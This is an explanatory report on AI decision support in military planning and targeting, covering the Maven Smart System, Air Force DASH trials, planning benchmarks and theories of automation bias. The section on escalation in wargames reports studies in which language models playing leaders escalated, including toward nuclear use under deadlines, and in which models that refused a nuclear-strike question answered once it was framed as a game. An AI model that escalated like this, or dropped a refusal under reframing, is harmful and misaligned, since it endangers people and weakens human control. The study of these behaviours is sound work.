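# Machine-Generated Options in Military Decision Support and the Risk of Automation Bias

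## How military decision support works and what automation bias is

A decision support system is software that analyses information and offers assessments or recommendations, leaving the decision to a person. Doctors and pilots have used such software for decades. Armed forces now use it to tell friendly units from enemy ones, route forces, distribute supplies and propose targets. Some of these systems include an option generator, which proposes targets or plans and often ranks them. The military calls an option a "course of action", meaning one possible plan for reaching the commander's goal, which the staff compares with others.

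The commander can formally refuse anything the software proposes, but people often misjudge automated advice. Automation bias is the tendency to follow such advice more than its accuracy warrants, while algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject good advice because a machine produced it. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, note that most military AI systems are still in development, that some are already in the field, and that evidence on how soldiers behave with them is limited.

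### How a staff chooses a plan

Military staffs had a method for planning operations long before software could help them, and a machine might take over parts of it. The US Army's version, called the military decision-making process, has seven steps, according to The Lightning Press, a publisher of military study guides. The staff receives a mission, analyses it, develops courses of action, war-games them (plays each one through against the enemy's likely responses), compares them, obtains the commander's approval for one, and writes the orders.

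A plan must pass five tests before it counts as an option, according to *Risk-Decision Methodology* (Brender, 2025), an article by a retired Army major who has taught the process. The plan must be suitable (it does what the mission needs), feasible (the unit has or can get the resources), distinguishable (it differs in substance from the other plans), acceptable (the benefits outweigh the drawbacks) and complete.

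To compare the surviving plans, staffs often use a decision matrix, a table that scores each plan on a few weighted criteria. Suppose a unit has to get past enemy air defences, either by suppressing them with artillery or by staging a deception that draws enemy attention elsewhere. In Brender's illustration, suppression gives the unit sixty minutes without enemy fire and deception gives it thirty. Suppose the staff also ranks the plans on ammunition saved, where deception comes first. Each plan gets two points for a first place and one for a second. Suppression wins by five points to four if the staff gives double weight to time free of fire, but deception wins by the same score if the staff gives double weight to ammunition instead, even though the facts about the plans have not changed. Captain Jonathan Schropfer, writing in *Army Chemical Review*, calls improper weighting a common mistake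 that yields incorrect results.

Staffs also cut corners. Brender found that planners habitually developed the one plan the commander already wanted, plus "two throwaways" to make up the number. He objects that this wastes the unchosen plans, which could serve as fallbacks if circumstances change or, if they are workable, as believable deceptions. His account is one instructor's experience, with no count of how often this happens, but it suggests that a machine offering three ranked options may be replacing either a genuine comparison of three plans or a formality.

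Software can assist at nearly every step. It can gather facts for the mission analysis, propose plans, simulate them and score them. Any ranking it produces depends on weights, as the matrix does, and the officer who reads the ranking may not know who chose those weights or why.

### From a sensor to an approved strike

Public descriptions of these systems mostly concern targeting, which US doctrine treats as a distinct planning cycle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides it into six phases: the commander sets objectives and guidance; staffs develop and prioritise targets; they match weapons to those targets; the commander decides and assigns forces; units plan and carry out the mission; and the force assesses the results. Planned targets go through the cycle in advance. Targets of opportunity come up during current operations, usually within the same 24 hours,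 and need a quicker response, so the time software saves matters most for them.

Suppose a drone films a truck under some trees. A computer-vision model, which is software trained on many labelled pictures to recognise objects, marks the truck as a possible missile launcher. An intelligence analyst looks at the image and confirms or corrects the label. To do this, the analyst uses tradecraft, the methods and standards for judging sources, reasoning and reporting uncertainty.

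The software then combines the sighting of the truck with whatever else the force knows about that spot, such as a radar return, an intercepted radio signal, or last week's satellite picture. Combining reports from different sources into one record of the same object is called data fusion. It works only if the reports concern the same truck and are independent of one another. Two reports that both derive from the drone's video look like corroboration but add no evidence beyond the video. To spot this, the analyst needs each report's provenance, the record of where and when it originated and what anyone has done to it since.

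If the label is confirmed, a targeting officer moves the truck into a workflow and nominates it as a target. The intelligence directorate helps analyze and validate the target. The civil-military staff identifies civilians and protected sites nearby. The legal adviser, whom US forces call the staff judge advocate, advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement. Meanwhile, the software proposes means of attack, such as different aircraft, and ranks them by how soon each could strike, how far it must fly and how much fuel it has. The operations staff compares these proposals and recommends one.

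The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, approves or refuses. After a strike, analysts study new imagery to judge the damage.

Each person in this chain passes on a conclusion, and the next person seldom repeats the work behind it. The commander may see the truck as an entry labeled "launcher" in a ranked list. The commander can question that entry, but will learn that an analyst was unsure about the shape under the trees only if someone recorded the doubt and the display shows it.

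### The Maven Smart System

The best documented system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 initiative to have software search drone video for objects of interest. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites a 2022 estimate by an executive at the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the firm's imagery. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

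Maven puts data from many sources on one map. According to the journalist Katrina Manson, the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. The sources include drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) also lists troop records, logistics and the state of supply chains. When a computer-vision model finds a possible target in a live video feed, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen, where the user can confirm or correct the label.

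DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a March 2026 demonstration of the system by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The user turns an object on the map into a detection with a few mouse clicks, and the detection enters a workflow on the same screen. The system then proposes courses of action, and the user picks one and acts on it. Staffs previously did this across eight or nine separate systems. Stanley used "course of action" to mean the choice of an aircraft or weapon for one target, whereas Army planners use it to mean a scheme for a whole operation.

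Maven also contains tools based on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A former chief technology officer for Maven told Manson that these models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action, which comes closer to planning in the older sense. According to CSIS, these tools ran on Anthropic's Claude until a contract dispute in 2026 led the Pentagon to order its suppliers to remove it. CSIS could not tell which model would replace it.

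Probasco (2024) classes Maven as a decision support system in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop it in a series of exercises. She writes that the old firing process was manual and open to error at every stage, from collecting data to granting permission. With Maven, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. Army leaders hoped firing units could make a thousand decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that load evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision. CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up targeting without sacrificing analytical rigour or judgement, but the figures it offers cover speed and staffing, not how often the faster decisions are right.

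Not everyone agrees on what Maven is for. A former senior defence official, in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), separated a platform that shows the situation and suggests targets for people to review from one through which commanders direct the fighting. The official called these "two fundamentally different things" and said that Maven, once a permanent programme, could in theory come to serve as the second. ("CJADC2" is the Pentagon's plan to link the sensors, weapons and commanders of all its services.)

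The directive in that title is a memorandum of 9 March 2026, in which Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a programme of record by the end of September. A programme of record has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan, which makes it about as permanent as a Pentagon programme can be. Use of Maven was already growing. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official's estimate of about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, a period in which the war with Iran began. All US combatant commands use the system, and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* describes its spread into logistics, force readiness and budgeting. Public information about the programme has not kept pace with its growth. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization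 linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that after the Pentagon renamed the office in charge of Maven the Super Intelligence Office, its spokespeople would not confirm who directed the programme.

Other militaries have similar tools. Israel has used Gospel and Lavender in Gaza to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. Ukraine uses Delta, GIS Arta and Kropyva to pool battlefield sensor data and derive recommendations from it. CSIS reports that NATO members also use Maven. Kahn and colleagues write that China is experimenting with decision support in its command structure, but they don't name a specific system.

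### Automation bias and related terms

Automation bias is relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, including when other evidence contradicts it. People take the machine's answer as a shortcut and stop looking, which Kahn and colleagues, quoting earlier psychological research, call a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing". Suppose the software labels a truck under trees a launcher, while an intercepted call on the same screen describes a delivery of drinking water to that spot. An analyst who reads both and reports the truck as a launcher without checking further shows automation bias.

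Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when the system labels a water tanker "launcher" and the force attacks it. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the system fails to mark a real launcher under netting a kilometre away, and an analyst who would have noticed it in unmarked video scrolls past. Omission errors are probably harder to find afterwards, because there is no recommendation on file to check.

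Algorithm aversion is rejecting automated advice because it comes from a machine, even though it is better than the alternative. For example, an analyst might overrule software that she knows tells launchers from tankers more reliably than she does, because she does not trust a computer with that task. Kahn and colleagues cite the real case of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to them, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on its own wrong judgement instead.

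Kahn and colleagues argue that a person cannot trust a machine too much and be averse to it at the same time, but that less of one failing does not necessarily mean more of the other. Someone who does not trust the machine too much may simply be using it well.

Using decision support well means following automated advice to the degree that its accuracy in the case at hand justifies, which is called calibrated reliance. For example, soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps told Probasco that they noticed an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, though it still worked, and went back to the developers to improve it.

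The words "in the case at hand" matter because a system can be accurate overall and still be wrong about most of the objects it marks. In an invented example, an area holds 1,000 trucks, of which 10 are launchers. The software puts boxes around 9 of the launchers and, wrongly, around one in twenty of the other trucks, which is about 50. It has classified roughly 95 per cent of all the trucks correctly, yet only 9 of the 59 or so boxes contain a launcher. An officer who hears "95 per cent accurate" and accepts every box will therefore be wrong more than four times in five, while one who ignores the boxes misses the 9 launchers the software found. The calibrated response is to treat a box as a reason to look more closely at that truck.

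### Wrong advice and wrong reliance

Wrong reliance is a fault in how people use the machine, and it is separate from a wrong recommendation, which is a fault of the machine or its data. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) make a similar distinction when they group the limits of decision support systems under scope, data and human-machine interaction.

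Problems of scope and data make the advice wrong. Software tends to fail in settings that differ from its training data. It can predict things that obey physical laws far better than it can predict what an enemy will do, and no system can remove all uncertainty about the enemy. Combat data are scarce, and enemy deception skews them. Interaction problems cause people to rely on the advice wrongly, as when a stressed staff trusts an output too readily or an organisation leans on a tool because it seems easy to use. Some problems fit both groups. A language model's invented justification for its answer is an error, and it also makes people more likely to accept the answer. CSET classes this as an interaction problem, though it could equally be classed as both.

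The two faults can occur separately or together:

| What the analyst does | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts it with good reason | Correct result | Commission error; the fault lies in the machine or its data |
| Accepts it without good reason | Correct result by luck; automation bias that nobody notices | Commission error with automation bias |
| Rejects it with good reason | Good advice lost, though the other evidence pointed against it | Error caught |
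| Rejects it without good reason | Good advice lost, possibly through algorithm aversion | Error avoided by luck |

Counting bad strikes does not measure automation bias. An analyst who accepts a wrong label from a reliable system, with nothing on the screen to contradict it, has made a commission error without automation bias, while one who approves every label without reading it is biased even if every label is right. To determine whether automation bias led a commander to approve a wrong target, an investigator has to establish what else the commander could see, how reliable the software had been on targets of that type, and how much time there was to check. Experimenters can set these conditions in advance, but reporters and investigators have to reconstruct them, often from classified records. Accounts of error in war frequently do not distinguish commission errors from automation bias.

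Kahn and colleagues think that critics too often blame the software for human error. They make an exception for procedures that require operators to carry out recommendations without critical thought. This exception may cover many cases, because operators rarely choose their own procedures or deadlines, and an operator with no time to check the advice can only accept or refuse it as a whole.

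## How software generates options and how good they are

How well an officer can check a machine's proposal depends partly on how the software produced it. Since the 1990s, developers have tried encoding human planners' rules, simulating how a battle might unfold, and, most recently, using a language model to write the plan.

### Rules and planning knowledge

The Course of Action Display and Evaluation Tool (CADET) was an early system of this sort. The Carnegie Group, a Pittsburgh company, began work on it in 1996 for US Army brigade staffs, with money from the Army and later from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. An officer gave the program a list of the units on both sides, a digital map and the main activities of a plan, and CADET worked out the details.

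It did so by breaking large tasks into smaller ones. Suppose the plan required a battalion to seize a hill beyond a river. CADET might use its stored knowledge of such tasks to add subtasks like scouting the crossing and moving artillery into range. It assigned each subtask to a unit, scheduled it and chose a route that limited travel time and exposure to enemy attack. It then used rules to predict the enemy's likely reaction, and added a friendly response. It also estimated casualties and the use of fuel and ammunition. If a unit was going to run low, CADET inserted a resupply task, which also had to be assigned to a unit and scheduled. The result was a timetable showing which unit does what, where and when.

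People still supplied the basic idea of the plan, and two experiments compared working out the details with the software and by hand. In the first, eight majors and lieutenant colonels received four hours of training. One group planned with the software and the other without it, then they swapped for a second scenario. The officers were generally satisfied with the software's plans and changed little in them, which may mean that the plans were good or that the officers did not check them closely.

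The second experiment used five scenarios from earlier military exercises, in which teams of four or five officers had typically spent three or four hours on a timetable. CADET needed less than two minutes of computing, and a retired officer spent about 20 minutes reviewing and lightly editing the result. This reduced the labour from about 16 person-hours to 0.4. Nine serving officers then graded both kinds of timetable without knowing which was which, and the average grades did not differ significantly. The finding on quality is weaker than the one on labour, because a moderate difference could easily go undetected in five scenarios, and the judges graded documents without seeing any plan carried out.

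### Simulating possible futures

DARPA's Deep Green project, from the late 2000s, left the planning to the commander and had the computer predict what would follow. The commander sketched a plan on a screen, and a component named Blitzkrieg simulated the ways the battle might go from there. A second component, Crystal Ball, scored these futures for likelihood, usefulness and flexibility, and showed the commander the best choices. It updated its picture of the battle as reports came in from the field.

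A simulation can expose a consequence that nobody wrote a rule for, but it depends on a model of the enemy, and CSET points out that software predicts physical processes better than human behaviour. A simulator can estimate when a column of trucks will run out of fuel, but it has much less basis for estimating whether the defenders will stand and fight.

Simulators have become faster since then, but generating plans is still harder than simulating them. *AGAMOTTO* (2026) describes a framework that can simulate the outcomes of tactical plans in real or near-real time. Its developers also tried to generate plans by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error over many simulated battles, but this took too long to be practical. Adding imitation learning, in which the software starts by copying examples, looked more promising. They have not yet finished a full evaluation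 with human participants.

### Language models as planners

A language model can draft military plans without hand-written planning rules or thousands of practice battles. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) of the US Army Research Laboratory used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo without retraining it. They put all the information in the prompt: excerpts from doctrine (six forms of manoeuvre, such as envelopment and infiltration, plus the standard tasks of attack and defence), the mission, a description of the terrain, and a list of every unit with its position. Within seconds the model returned several plans, each with a name, a purpose and a sketch. The user picked one and typed corrections, and the model revised it. Once the user approved the plan, a simulator played it out several times and reported the losses.

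The test used a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. Goecks and Waytowich concluded that their system produced sound plans faster than the alternatives they tested, which included a human expert and reinforcement learning.

The enemy in this test was easy to plan against. It moved to fixed positions at the crossings and fired at whatever came into range, so it could not exploit a predictable plan. The two human corrections were also the same in every trial. One was to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The other was to assign the scout to one bridge and split the remaining ground forces into two groups, one for each enemy artillery unit. These corrections make up a large part of a battle plan, so the results for the corrected versions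 reflect a person's tactics as well as the model's.

Later models are far more capable, and armed forces already use them. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used Claude through Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Staff colleges are trying them too. Delaporte (2026), in *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement*, quotes an account of a November 2025 wargame at the US Army's staff college, according to which AI sped up the exercise and helped novice planners apply doctrine more deeply. Delaporte herself warns of automation bias among less experienced users.

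Outsiders cannot easily judge how good the military's own systems are. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) note that secrecy makes it difficult to tell how mature existing systems are, and that public tests of complete systems are scarce. Their paper, *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, proposes a general design for an "AI staff officer" that would combine rules, learned models and language models across the whole planning phase.

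Public tests can also have basic faults. Vidra and Kanhai (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, built a small benchmark that pits generated plans against each other, and found that the scenario description had no effect on the plans because the program stored it as a label and never used it. Before they fixed this, a plan could score well without responding to the situation.

### How a ranking can mislead

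Whichever method produces the options, the software usually puts them in order, and the order depends on weights just as it does in a staff's decision matrix. Suppose a staff must choose between two supply routes, and the software scores each from 0 to 10 on speed, safety and capacity:

| Route | Speed | Safety | Capacity | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
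| A | 9 | 4 | 6 | 6.9 | 6.4 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6.6 | 6.8 |

Each route's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by its weight. Route A's first total is 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.9, which puts it ahead of B. If the programmer moves a tenth of the weight from speed to safety, B scores higher. With the weight on capacity fixed at 0.2, B overtakes A when the weight on speed drops below about 0.46.

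The weights set how much danger to the drivers is worth accepting for an earlier delivery. That is a commander's decision, but a list reading "1. Route A, 2. Route B" does not show it. The scores also involve judgement, because someone had to decide that the danger on Route A deserves a 4 rather than a 3, and that choice affects the result.

*COA-GPT* rated its plans with a game score that added ten points for each enemy unit destroyed and each unit that advanced over a bridge, and subtracted ten for each friendly unit that was lost or retreated back across. On that scale, a plan that loses five units to destroy five scores the same as one that loses none and destroys none, if they are otherwise equal. Many commanders would prefer one of these plans to the other, though they would not all choose the same one.

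A commander who can see the weights can challenge them, but a missing option is harder to notice. Suppose there was a ferry, Route C, that would have scored 8 on speed, 8 on safety and 7 on capacity. Its total would be 7.8 under either set of weights, well above both roads. If the software searches only the road network, it will never list the ferry, and the commander couldn't tell from the ranking of A and B that the ferry exists. Asking for more options might not help, because the software could return a hundred variations on the same two roads.

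### The US Air Force's trials

The most extensive public comparison of human and machine planning is a series of US Air Force events called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. At each two-week event in Las Vegas, programmers from several companies and the Air Force write software alongside battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. The battle managers then work through simulated battles with and without the software.

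In the first sprint, held in April 2025, US and Canadian personnel handled one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the software. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that they made decisions seven times faster with the software and produced three times as many valid solutions, while the machines' error rate was about the same as the humans'. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the unaided run came first.

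The second sprint, in July 2025, had the narrower task of choosing the best available weapon for an already identified target. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force recalled in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software produced ten options in roughly eight seconds, while the human team took 16 minutes to produce three. Other official figures differ. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports a thirty-fold increase in options. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave the gain in speed as sixteen-fold, whereas Claude's times imply a gain of about 120-fold. The figures may describe different teams or tasks, but the public accounts do not reconcile them.

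All of them agree that the software was faster and produced more options, but the results on quality are less impressive. *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports Ohlund's statement to DefenseScoop that software and humans had similar error rates, and that about 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were viable and valid. He said that one fix would have raised this above 90 per cent. General Claude gave an example of a bad option, in which the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud.

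Volume makes such errors harder to catch. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A person reading all of one tool's solutions in the same time would have about 0.6 seconds for each. In practice the battle manager reads the top of a ranked list, so the quality of the ranking matters more than the number of options. Still, some of the extra options were useful. One sergeant told DefenseScoop that he would automatically have sent a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate something, when a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew.

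In the third sprint, in September 2025, people and software built whole courses of action, including supporting aircraft, fuel, timing and risk. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options met the same standard.

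Ohlund gave most of the reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately took the human participants outside their normal training, gave them an hour and put them under stress. One was a junior airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of unfamiliar material, which the software retained but people forgot under pressure. The company behind the 97 per cent figure had also cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its tool could use. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model, and Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

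The comparison also favors the machines because it sets the best of several against typical human performance. A fairer test would compare best with best, or average with average. The Air Force evaluated the plans, but neither account identifies the judges or says whether they knew which plans came from software. The older CADET experiment was stricter about this.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool. The first proposed what to do about a target, the second ranked the weapons that could do it, and the third added the supporting forces. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain who said that his team could complete five or six taskings in the time that one had taken a week earlier. The battle managers who judged the tools' output were also helping the developers improve it, so they were not independent evaluators. Ohlund told DefenseScoop,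 in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that the data analysis was continuing. Errors compound when tools are linked in this way. If each tool were right nine times in ten, independently of the others, all three would be right only about 73 per cent of the time.

In these trials, the organisers wrote the scenarios and added weather by hand, and nobody carried out the winning plans against a real opponent who was trying to deceive the sensors. The published results do not include how often a battle manager accepted a bad recommendation or rejected a good one. They therefore give some evidence about the quality of the advice but very little about automation bias. The Air Force seems to want harder tests. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes a later sprint in which the rules of engagement changed during play, and quotes Ohlund on moving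 towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Henley gives no performance figures.

### What language models leave out

The software in the third DASH sprint worked from a briefing package, which the most successful company had tidied first. Real staffs start with documents that are incomplete and sometimes contradict one another. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on mission analysis, the earlier stage in which a staff uses such documents to define the problem before proposing any plan. Most of the research team works for Scale AI, which sells planning software to the military. The company's advertisement, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, promises faster planning, but the benchmark is a better guide to quality.

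Military planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for a sound analysis. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62 per cent of the requirements. Across the main group of 16 models, the pass rate was 58 per cent when a single document stated the answer, 49 per cent when the model had to combine several facts, and 33 per cent when it had to infer something that no document stated. The pass rate was especially low, at 31 per cent, for identifying what the commander still needed to find out.

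About six in ten failures were omissions. In one scenario, a document named seven partner governments, but the model's analysis mentioned only "willing regional partners". A busy reader would probably not notice the problem, but a staff could not plan from that phrase. Omissions at this stage can also narrow later options, since a planner who doesn't know about a partner's airfield will not propose using it. Outright mistakes were less common, though every analysis contained some, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

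The models' score of 62 per cent means that they missed many things that experts wanted, but nobody knows whether a human staff would have missed fewer. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not collect human analyses, because each would have taken a planning team a week or more. Another language model did the grading, and four qualified planners checked a sample. The planners agreed only moderately with one another, and the grading model's scores matched theirs about as closely as another planner's would have. Raising the tested models' reasoning effort changed scores only slightly and in no consistent direction, so more computing time does not seem to solve the problem.

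### Escalation in wargames

A plan can be complete and feasible and still use too much force. To study this, researchers have had language models play national leaders in simulated crises. In an influential 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, one model at a time controlled eight countries for 14 simulated days, and several of the models tended to escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), a partial replication, describes the scoring, in which a peaceful step such as opening negotiations could earn −2 points and a nuclear attack earned 60. Average scores can mislead because one nuclear attack outweighs 29 peace initiatives, so a few extreme games can raise the average considerably.

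Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The choices ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance.

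Deadlines changed the models' behaviour. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games against the other models but won 75 per cent of those with a deadline, while Claude Sonnet 4 won every open-ended game but only a third of those with a deadline. Payne describes one model that was passive without a deadline but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. This is a problem for decision support because commanders want the software most when time is short. A model's restraint in tests without a deadline is also poor evidence of how it will behave under one.

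Payne's games had no human players, so they cannot show that people would have been more restrained. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same US–China crisis scenario. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. This is the most direct evidence that models escalate more than people do, but the models tested are now several generations old.

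Newer studies confirm that the framing of a prompt affects how models respond. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models on a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt emphasised coercion, and emphasising norms strongly reduced escalation. The study counted harsh rhetoric and economic pressure as escalation, as well as military moves, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean more violence. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) asked nine models directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, and several refused to answer. All nine took part when the study presented the same decision as a move in an academic game.

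None of these experiments had a model advising a staff that could reject its suggestions, so they do not predict how many strikes a military would order. But they suggest that the wording of a prompt can affect the options as much as the weights affect their ranking. A commander reading a list of options would need to know the prompt, which a contractor may have written long before the crisis.

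## Theories of why people rely too much or too little on machines

Two officers can approve the same bad recommendation for different reasons. One skims it because reading it is tedious, while the other reads it and doubts it but approves it because a refusal would be hard to defend. A clearer display might help the first officer but would not help the second, so it matters which explanation is right, although several can apply to the same person.

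### Why people might approve too much

The simplest explanation is that people accept recommendations to avoid the work of checking them. If so, they will check less when checking takes more steps, even if they have plenty of time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on AI risks, cites an experiment that fits this prediction, in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI system's errors when a correction took extra effort. The same explanation predicts that officers using a targeting screen will approve more bad targets if approval takes one click and refusal requires a written reason. One remedy is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegating work to AI, cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, but that people prefer designs that require less effort.

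People may also defer to software as they would to a senior expert. Michael Hay, a US Army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that AI output looks authoritative because it is confident and precise, and that soldiers mistake a statistical prediction for definitive guidance. His example is Israel's Gospel, which attaches colour-coded estimates of collateral damage to its lists of targets. If deference is the cause, presentation should strongly affect approvals. For example, officers should approve more targets shown with a green marker than with the words "between two and fifteen civilians", even when both express the same estimate. An officer might also check carefully, find a problem and still defer to the software, which the effort explanation does not predict.

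Another explanation is that people monitor machines poorly when they have too much to do. An officer who is watching a live feed, answering a radio and reviewing targets has to neglect something, and will probably neglect whatever has gone well lately. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a paper on how people oversee AI agents, notes that reliable automation can lead people to monitor it less, and that a user can keep reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention. If workload is the cause, the officer would catch more errors with somebody else answering the radio, whereas an officer who was merely saving effort would not improve much. Time pressure may not have the same effect as a second task. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, describes the evidence on its effects as ambiguous and suggests that they depend on the task.

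Targeting also involves a chain of people, and each may assume that someone else has done the checking. This diffusion of responsibility implies that an extra reviewer can make the review worse. Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 60 per cent of errors. Two who worked independently and just as hard would catch 84 per cent, because the second would find 60 per cent of those the first missed. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and catches only 30 per cent, the pair catches 51 per cent, fewer than one reviewer working alone. The software can feel like another colleague. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, which concentrates on military uses, warns that an interface can become a "moral buffer" that weakens users' sense of responsibility, especially if they see it as a legitimate authority.

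The last explanation is career risk, which can lead officers to rely too much on a machine even when their attention and judgement are sound. Hay points out in a Modern War Institute article that commanders who follow their own judgement and turn out to be wrong may look negligent, while those who followed the AI can say that they used the most advanced tool available. The effect can be large. Suppose an officer expects one unit of blame for approving a wrong target, and five units for refusing a real launcher that later fires on friendly troops. Let *p* be the officer's estimate of the chance that the recommendation is right. The expected blame is 1 × (1 − *p*) for approving and 5 × *p* for refusing, so approving is safer for the officer whenever *p* is above one in six. If *p* is 20 per cent, the expected blame is 0.8 units for approving and 1.0 for refusing, so the officer approves the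 target even though it is probably wrong.

This officer may know exactly how accurate the software is, so a course on its limitations would not change the decision, but changing the blame would. In general, if a wrong approval brings blame *a* and a wrong refusal brings blame *b*, the officer approves when *p*, the probability that the recommendation is right, exceeds *a* / (*a* + *b*). If an inquiry into civilian deaths instead brings five times as much blame as a missed launcher, the threshold rises to five in six, and the same officer refuses recommendations that are 80 per cent likely to be right. A threshold other than one half may be proper, because the two mistakes do different amounts of harm, but it becomes a problem when the blame is out of proportion to the harm.

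It isn't obvious whether fear of blame pushes officers toward the machine or away from it in practice. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, cite research in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a person. A board of inquiry that shared this attitude would give officers a reason to avoid the machine, which is the opposite of what Hay expects.

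### Bainbridge's argument

These explanations concern the moment of review. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, addressed what happens to the reviewer over years. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where a computer ran the process and a human operator stood by in case something went wrong.

Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including the rare and difficult cases. But operators learn to handle difficult cases by doing the ordinary work. People recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they develop this kind of knowledge only by acting on it and seeing the results. An experienced operator who has spent a long time just monitoring may therefore have lost the necessary skill. The monitor also lacks a current picture of the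 plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to step in suddenly cannot do that, even though an emergency demands more skill than usual.

The first people to supervise an automated system still have the skills they learned without it, so the loss of skill may not show for years. Bainbridge thought that the systems of her time were "riding on" these skills, which later generations of operators would not have. She concluded that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, having them practise on a simulator.

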